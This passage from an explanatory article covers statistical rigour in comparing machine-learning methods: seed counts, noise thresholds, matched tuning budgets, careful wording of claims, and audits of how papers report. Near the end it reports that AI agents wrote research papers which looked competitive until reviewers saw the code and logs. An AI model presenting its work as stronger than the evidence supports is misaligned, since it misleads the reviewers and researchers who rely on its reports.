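Xu recommends testing at least two model sizes, the larger with at least four times as many parameters, with both short and long training runs at each size. Xu also asks authors to report how much compute they used to tune each method and which settings failed. These details help readers judge whether the predicted settings are likely to suit a larger model.

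The noise floor then gives a rough test for a gap between two single runs. If the results follow a bell curve and both methods vary equally, the gap has to exceed the following multiples of the measured standard deviation to count as significant at the 5 per cent level:

| Repeats used to measure the noise | Gap needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 3.0 |

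With few repeats the threshold is high, because the noise estimate is unreliable. If ten repeats of the unchanged code give final losses with a standard deviation of 0.004 nats, one run of the new method would have to beat one run of the old by about 0.013 nats. Applying this threshold to a much larger model assumes that the noise is no greater at that size. Repeats at two or three sizes can show whether noise tends to grow with model size.

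Often a laboratory runs only the new method at large scale and compares the result with a prediction from smaller baseline runs. Error in that prediction adds uncertainty to the comparison. The laboratory can roughly estimate this error by predicting its largest baseline run from the smaller ones and comparing the prediction with the actual result.

The report should claim only what these tests showed. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues say that authors should always flag extrapolation, and Chen and colleagues say that authors who can't repeat a process should limit their claim to the one run they observed. A laboratory could write: "The new optimiser saved 15 to 20 per cent of tokens at three sizes up to 1 billion parameters, with five seeds each. In a single comparison at 30 billion parameters, its final loss was 0.02 nats lower." With this wording, the laboratory doesn't claim that another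 seed would give the same result at 30 billion parameters, or that the optimiser would save tokens at 300 billion.

### Keeping the cost down

The invented comparison takes 112 runs, or 132 with the simple baseline, and researchers could reasonably object that they can't do that many. Shelar and Desell's red-teaming searches took 20 processor-hours per run. At that rate, 112 runs would take about three months on one processor, or under five days on 20. For slower experiments, that many runs may be impossible.

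But some of the most useful steps take no extra runs. Suppose a team has enough computing for 36 tuning runs and had planned to spend them all on the variant. It could improve the comparison in this order:

| Step | Extra runs |
|---|---|
| Disclose the tuning effort, ranges, budget and every logged run | 0 |
| Compare averages with an interval, instead of the best run with an average | 0 |
| Split the 36 tuning runs equally, with 6 configurations of each method | 0 |
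| Run the simple baseline on 5 seeds | 5 |
| Run both chosen configurations on 5 new seeds | 10 |
| Increase all three to 20 new seeds | 45 |

Running five seeds per method would rule out some large errors, but in this example a team could reliably detect only gains of about 11 failures or more. A team that runs only five seeds can still publish its result, as long as it doesn't call a gain of 3 an established improvement.

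Using fewer runs on poor configurations can also make the comparison more precise without adding runs overall. The original team could try each of its 12 configurations once, then give two more seeds to the best four. Tuning would take 20 runs per method instead of 36. The 32 runs saved across both methods would allow 36 reporting seeds per method within the same total of 112. If the averages stayed the same, the interval for the gain would be about 0.4 to 5.6, which excludes zero. The choice of configuration would be slightly less reliable, but equally so for both methods.

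How thorough a comparison should be depends on how the result will be used. Xu points out that a much larger search for good settings may be worthwhile before a trillion-token training run, provided the search is counted as part of the resources needed to adopt the method. For a small experiment that nobody will build on soon, a limited comparison and a cautious claim may be enough.

### Wording the claim

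The wording should tell readers how strong the evidence is without making them work it out from a table. For the invented comparison, suitable and unsuitable claims would be:

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Supported: 40 seeds per method, planned in advance | "On this chatbot, with 2,000 queries per run and equal tuning, the new method found 3 more confirmed failures per run than the old one (95% interval 0.5 to 5.5)." |
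| Suggestive: 20 seeds per method | "The new method averaged 17 failures per run and the old one 14. The interval for the difference, −0.5 to 6.5, includes zero, so we have not established an improvement." |
| Unsupported: best run against an average | "Our method finds twice as many failures as the previous best." |

Even the supported version of the claim applies to only one chatbot. It doesn't mean that the new method is better at red-teaming in general, or that it will win in most single runs. If results follow a bell curve, one run of the variant would beat one run of the baseline about 65 per cent of the time.

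The suggestive version should not become "the methods perform equally well" either, since the interval includes gains of up to 6.5 failures. Chen and colleagues describe a real case of careful wording by the developers of AIDE², a research agent that rewrites itself. The developers tested whether an agent discovered by AIDE² was better at improving other agents than one designed by engineers. With three seeds each, the final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

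The evidence in a paper is usually stronger for some claims than for others, so Xu attaches labels such as "controlled" or "emerging" to individual claims instead of whole papers. A paper on a new optimiser might have controlled evidence that the optimiser saves tokens in small models but only emerging evidence that the saving lasts in large ones. If the abstract merges these claims into "trains language models 1.4 times faster", careful wording in the results section will do little to correct the overstatement.

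### How often do papers report this?

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own AI systems as recursively self-improving. The shares that reported each practice were:

| Practice | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Tested the result on tasks not used to select it | 60% |
| Gave a measure of uncertainty for the main result | 51% |
| Compared methods at a matched budget | 37% |
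| Repeated the whole process at least twice and tested the results | 22% |

Seventy-three per cent of the studies reported a single run of the process or didn't say how many runs were made. The true figures are probably worse than those in the table, because an AI assistant did the first round of coding. When a person independently coded a random sample, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. Of the 22 self-described recursive studies in that sample, only 45 per cent used separate test tasks and 14 per cent tested repeated runs. These figures are rough because there were so few studies.

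Researchers in evolutionary computation have discussed these problems for much longer, but their papers have large gaps too. Da Ros and colleagues checked 168 papers published between 2016 and 2025 in one track of a leading conference. The average paper included 62 per cent of the applicable items on their checklist, even though partial information counted as a yes. Authors usually reported average results but often left out the ranges they searched and the random seeds. Only three papers provided enough material to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors.

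Reporting did not clearly improve over the ten years. Papers nominated for a best-paper award were 64 per cent complete, against 61 per cent for the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. Authors therefore seem to have had little to gain from fuller reporting. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues suggest that researchers also neglect good practice because sound experiments are complicated to set up and there are few practical examples to follow.

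Papers also often omit costs. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, a small 2026 audit, covered eight well-known papers that introduced tests for AI agents, and none disclosed what it cost to run the models. One person did all the scoring, but checking whether a paper gives any cost figures takes little judgement. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether two agents had equal budgets.

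Some conferences now require checklists. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors whether they report error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Under its guidance, reproduced in *Rollout Cards* (2026), authors should state which source of variation the bars cover, and they may use bars of one standard error if they label them. In the invented comparison, those bars would run from 12.9 to 15.1 for the baseline and from 15.7 to 18.3 for the variant. Many readers would take the gain as established because the bars don't overlap, although the 95 per cent interval for the difference includes zero.

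A checklist also depends on honest and accurate answers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that someone who invented their results could complete the NeurIPS checklist or REFORMS, a 32-item list for research that uses machine learning. NeurIPS has tried an AI assistant that compares authors' answers with their papers, but it can only confirm that a paper contains error bars, not that they came from real runs.

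Automated checks are also weakest on tuning budgets, the item that most needs checking in a comparison. Da Ros and colleagues built a system that agreed with human assessors on 77 per cent of checklist items overall, but on only 46 per cent of judgements about whether a paper stated its budget.

Publishing the code and the log of every run lets reviewers check what the report says. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents wrote 117 research papers, some of which looked competitive when reviewers saw only the text. When reviewers could also see the code and logs, scores fell sharply, and almost all the papers dropped below the acceptance threshold.
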